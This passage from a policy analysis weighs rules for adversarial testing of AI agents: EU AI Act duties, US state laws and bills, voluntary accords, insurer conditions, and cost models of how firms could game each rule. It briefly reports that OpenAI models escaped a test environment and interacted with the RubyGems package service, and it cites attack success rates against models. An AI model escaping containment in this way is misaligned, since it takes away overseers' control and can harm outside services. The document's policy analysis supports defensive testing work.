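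A test that costs $20,000 is then worth running once a year, one that costs $180,000 once every three years, and one that costs $200 about every five weeks. A hundredfold price cut therefore justifies testing ten times as often. The figures are invented, the formula assumes each test finds every flaw, and lawmakers didn't use it. But it may explain why rules require scans more often than penetration tests, and penetration tests more often than full simulated attacks on banks.

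The price of testing also affects who has to do it. The EU requires its three-yearly exercise only for firms whose failure could harm many others, and the Safeguards Rule exempts the smallest firms. If automated attacks reduce the cost of a useful test to $200, the case for these limits weakens, although a small firm would still have to pay to fix any problems the test found.

### The EU's AI Act

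AI-specific rules mostly bind developers. The table covers the main rules and proposals, including several American ones:

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Duties on developers | Duties on deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Adversarial testing of the most capable models | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Robustness and security of high-risk systems | None, unless they are also the provider |
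| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies promise outside auditors and internal standards | None |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Not law | Evaluation of frontier models | None |
| Bank supervision | Under way | None directly | Banks must satisfy their supervisors |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets the clearest duty, requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. These risks are specific to the most capable models and could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale, so they do not include a retailer's refund losses.

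The article's testing duty applies to the model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, which reproduces the act's explanatory text, providers have this duty whether they sell the model alone or inside a product, and should evaluate it particularly before first putting it on the market. Nobody has to repeat the test for each agent that other businesses build with the model, although the vending-machine test showed that weaknesses in an agent's prices and orders appear only in the agent itself.

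Article 55 doesn't specify how many attempts a test must include or what counts as a pass. Until European standards are ready, providers can show compliance by following a code of practice. A provider that follows neither must convince the Commission that its own method is adequate. Following a standard will create a legal presumption of compliance, but following the code doesn't. Because testing must reflect the "state of the art", the duty should become stricter as attackers improve, and a test that was adequate in 2025 may not be adequate later.

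The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office can now ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's first formal requests for information covered how providers protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor products after release.

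It is less clear how far these powers reach when a test itself does harm. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties run from the start of a model's main training to its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, pointed out that the act is product legislation about placing products on the market, so applying the powers to an unreleased model raises difficult questions. A duty to report incidents is also of little use if the regulator learns of them from someone else. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

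Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The article, as published by Mishcon de Reya, also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as inputs designed to make a model err. A provider could hardly show that it meets these requirements without attacking its own system, but the article doesn't specify how much effort this testing should involve. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

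High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The list would not normally cover a refund agent, but it could cover an agent that decides who gets store credit. A retailer that counts as the provider of such an agent would itself have to meet Article 15.

A week before these duties were due to start in August 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards and guidelines were still unfinished. The delay covers deployers' duties for high-risk systems as well as providers' (Data Protection Report, 2026). Smaller companies get simpler paperwork and lower penalties, but White & Case notes that they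 must still meet many of the same substantive requirements. The relief therefore reduces the cost of proving compliance more than the cost of testing and repair.

### American defences, promises and bills

Texas and Colorado have made adversarial testing grounds for a legal defence instead of requiring it. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a firm isn't liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including adversarial testing. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence, but only if the firm also cured the violation and followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

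Both developers and deployers can use such defences, but only against actions the state brings under those laws, not against a customer's negligence claim. Colorado's original act covered discrimination by high-risk systems, and most of Texas's prohibitions concern intentional misuse, so neither defence would much help a retailer whose agent had sent a customer's refund to a thief.

The federal government has relied on commitments from AI companies. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those that Anthropic, Google,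 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The companies also set the minimum standards themselves. Breaking the promises could still count against a company in court.

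Three bills before Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who tests and what happens next:

| Bill | Who tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
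| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use |

Who tests an agent affects both the cost of testing and the candour of the results. A developer that pays its own verifier can favour a lenient one. That may be why the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had a new Commerce Department official license and oversee the verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for business, but the government has to recruit people who can attack a frontier model well.

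The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its backers promise civil penalties and minimum standards that states can exceed, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

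An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, comes closer to defining a good test. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would attack models with techniques that match or exceed those it expects from real attackers, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day.

All four bills are aimed at developers of advanced models. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, said the July version would cover only a "handful of companies" and spare startups. The retailer and the florist would have no new duties, but they would benefit if the tests made the models they rent more resistant to attack.

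Banks are the deployers most likely to face testing demands soon. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are scrutinising banks' AI agents, their cybersecurity safeguards and their ability to recover from serious disruptions. Bank supervisors can ask for evidence of testing during an ordinary review, without a new statute, and can ask for more as testing gets cheaper.

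### What each design would cost and how firms could game it

Regulators who wanted deployers to test could choose among several kinds of rules. The florist from the earlier example, whose agent has ten weaknesses that together cause $5,000 of harm a year, helps illustrate what these rules would cost. Each attempt again costs $0.05, plus an average of $0.20 to clear false flags.

| Design | Cost to the florist | Easiest way to game it | Effect on the incentive to look |
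|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of attempts | About $2,500 for 10,000 attempts | Use a weak attacker | The firm looks, but not hard |
| Pass mark | About $75 for 300 attempts | Choose an easy test and retake it | Rewards finding nothing |
| Test at every change | About $10 per change for 200 saved attacks | Bundle changes or call them minor | Directs testing to new weaknesses |
| Deadline for fixes | $500 for a restriction, up to $25,000 for repairs | Rate weaknesses as minor | Discourages looking if testing is optional |
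| Disclosure of results | Little, if the developer has the duty | Publish only flattering tests | Can discourage optional tests |
| Safe harbour | Nothing unless the florist uses it | Take the listed steps and stop | Encourages looking |
| Insurer's conditions | About $0.50 for a share of a pooled test | Describe the agent misleadingly | Depends on how results affect the premium |

A rule that requires a fixed number of attempts is easy to check but quickly goes out of date. When an attempt cost $5, the best number for the retailer was 721. At $0.05 it is about 72,000, so a rule set at the old price would require only a hundredth of the worthwhile attempts. A minimum budget would have needed less updating, because the best attack spending on the assumed discovery curve is $3,600 at either price. But a firm can satisfy a budget rule by overpaying a friendly tester. A third rule could require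 the firm to keep testing until it has spent a set amount, such as $2,500, without finding anything new. This adjusts to the price of attempts and to how vulnerable the agent is. Under any of these rules, though, a firm that uses a weak attacker would stop too early.

The strength of the attacker matters even more for a pass mark. Suppose a rule required an attack success rate below 5 per cent on the coding test in Anthropic's September system card. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would have passed against the original attacker, while the two Fable models would have failed. All four would have failed against the stronger attacker, even with the extra safeguard on. A pass mark therefore needs a standard for the attacker too, like the one in the 2025 Senate bill.

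Allowing retakes also weakens a test. If an agent gives in to 2 per cent of attacks and must survive 100 in a row, it passes about 13 per cent of the time. If the firm can run ten independent tests and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises to 76 per cent, for $50 in attack costs. A regulator can prevent this by making firms register each test in advance and report every run. The test should also include honest requests.

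Testing at every change has the best support from the fuzzing record, where recent changes introduced most of the bugs found. It is also affordable if the rule lets firms match the test to the change. Rerunning 200 saved attacks costs $10, while weekly runs of 2,000 new attacks would cost $26,000 a year including false flags, more than five times the harm the florist's agent could cause. The definition of a change then matters, because a firm that has to test after each edit may save up its edits for months, and a rule that treated an urgent security fix like any other change could delay the fix. Deployers also may not know when a developer has changed the model they rent, so the developer would have to tell them.

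A deadline for fixes addresses the work of repairing vulnerabilities, which cheap attacks do not reduce. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach by requiring manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities without delay. The Safeguards Rule is more lenient. It requires a firm to adjust its security programme in light of test results but lets it accept a risk if it explains this in its written assessment.

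A sensible deadline would let the florist restrict its agent's refunds, or remove the refund tool, instead of repairing all ten weaknesses. Larger firms would need deadlines that vary with severity, because a firm that can repair ten weaknesses a year can't promise to fix 16 within a month. A strict deadline could also lead to hasty patches. In the AI Cyber Challenge study, reviewers rejected more than a third of the automated patches that had passed automatic checks.

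The deadline starts only when the firm finds a problem. A firm that doesn't have to test can avoid the whole expense by not looking for problems, so a deadline works better alongside a duty to test.

The same is true of disclosure. In the earlier models, a duty to publish bad results can make an optional test less attractive. If testing is compulsory, the firm can't avoid publishing by choosing not to test. The duty should cover the test's method as well as its result. Developers should generally bear it, since one published result can serve hundreds of deployers. If publishing the details would give criminals working attacks, a regulator can receive them in confidence, as Article 55 provides for information from frontier developers.

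Safe harbours reward firms for testing, but whether they make anyone safer depends on their conditions. Suppose the law made the retailer pay for all harm from its agent, except harm from weaknesses it had found by testing. The retailer could spend $3,600 on attacks, find 16 weaknesses and escape $80,700 of liability a year without repairing any of them. Under Colorado's condition that the firm also cure the problem, the retailer would have to spend another $40,300 on repairs, which would protect customers. Texas's defence doesn't itself require a cure, so it is a poorer model for accidental weaknesses.

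If a safe harbour protects firms that complete a list of approved steps, testing beyond the list gives a firm no extra legal protection and may reveal weaknesses it would have to fix. The safe harbour should therefore cover only the weaknesses a firm has found and fixed, leaving it liable for others that a reasonable test would have exposed.

Insurers can set testing conditions without legislation and revise them at each renewal. If 500 florists rent the same agent, their insurer could test it once with 5,000 attempts for $250, or $0.50 per florist, though the test would miss weaknesses in any one shop's refund policy. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is meant to combine independent adversarial testing, certification and insurance. Insurers can avoid the problem described earlier, of premiums that discourage testing, by giving a discount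 for testing and fixing, whatever the first result was. They have little claims history on agents so far, so early conditions may be based on guesses about which tests prevent losses.

### The case against mandates

Opponents of testing mandates can point out that nobody has a reliable test of whether an agent is safe, as the earlier experiments showed. A regulation that names a method could force firms to keep paying for it long after criminals have switched to other attacks. The EU's delay shows that standards can be slow to arrive, and the SAFE AI Act's 18 months is longer than some models stay on the market.

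A second objection is to the number of rules. Dean Ball, in a draft federal statute, warns that a patchwork of state and local rules on developers chills innovation and unduly burdens startups and open-source projects in particular. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write several state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Neither concern applies equally to deployers. Ball's draft would leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so the retailer could still face different rules in every state where it sells.

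Testing mandates can also divert scarce engineers from repairs. If a firm's engineers can repair only ten weaknesses a year, a rule requiring them to document thousands of extra attempts may leave them time to repair only eight. Testing powerful models can also endanger outsiders, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed, so rules that require more tests should also require containment.

The argument for a mandate is that firms that bear little of the harm won't test without one, however cheap testing becomes. Liability could correct this if injured customers sued, but few people will sue a florist over a $50 refund. Courts also act only after someone has been hurt. There is also too little public information about developers for customers to reward the careful ones.

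The effect of a mandate depends on who bears the harm now. If the retailer already bears 60 per cent of it, it makes about 14,400 attempts and repairs the weaknesses it finds. Requiring 72,000 attempts would expose 2.3 more weaknesses and benefit society by about $2,900 a year, after subtracting the cost of attacks and repairs. If the paperwork cost more than that, the mandate would do more harm than good.

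If the retailer bears 40 per cent of the harm, it would do nothing without a mandate, so a duty to test and repair would produce the full gain of $36,700. A duty only to test would add the cost of the attacks and produce no gain, since the retailer would still lose money on every repair. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest where most of the harm falls on outsiders, but it holds only if the mandate also requires repairs.

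The lack of a reliable safety test is a good argument against a legal pass mark, but a weaker one against modest duties, such as testing a new payment tool, rerunning old attacks after a model change and recording who tested what. The Safeguards Rule also shows how a regulator can avoid locking firms into one testing method. It sets a default timetable that a small compliance team can follow, ties the scope of testing to each firm's own risks and lets firms replace the timetable with something better.
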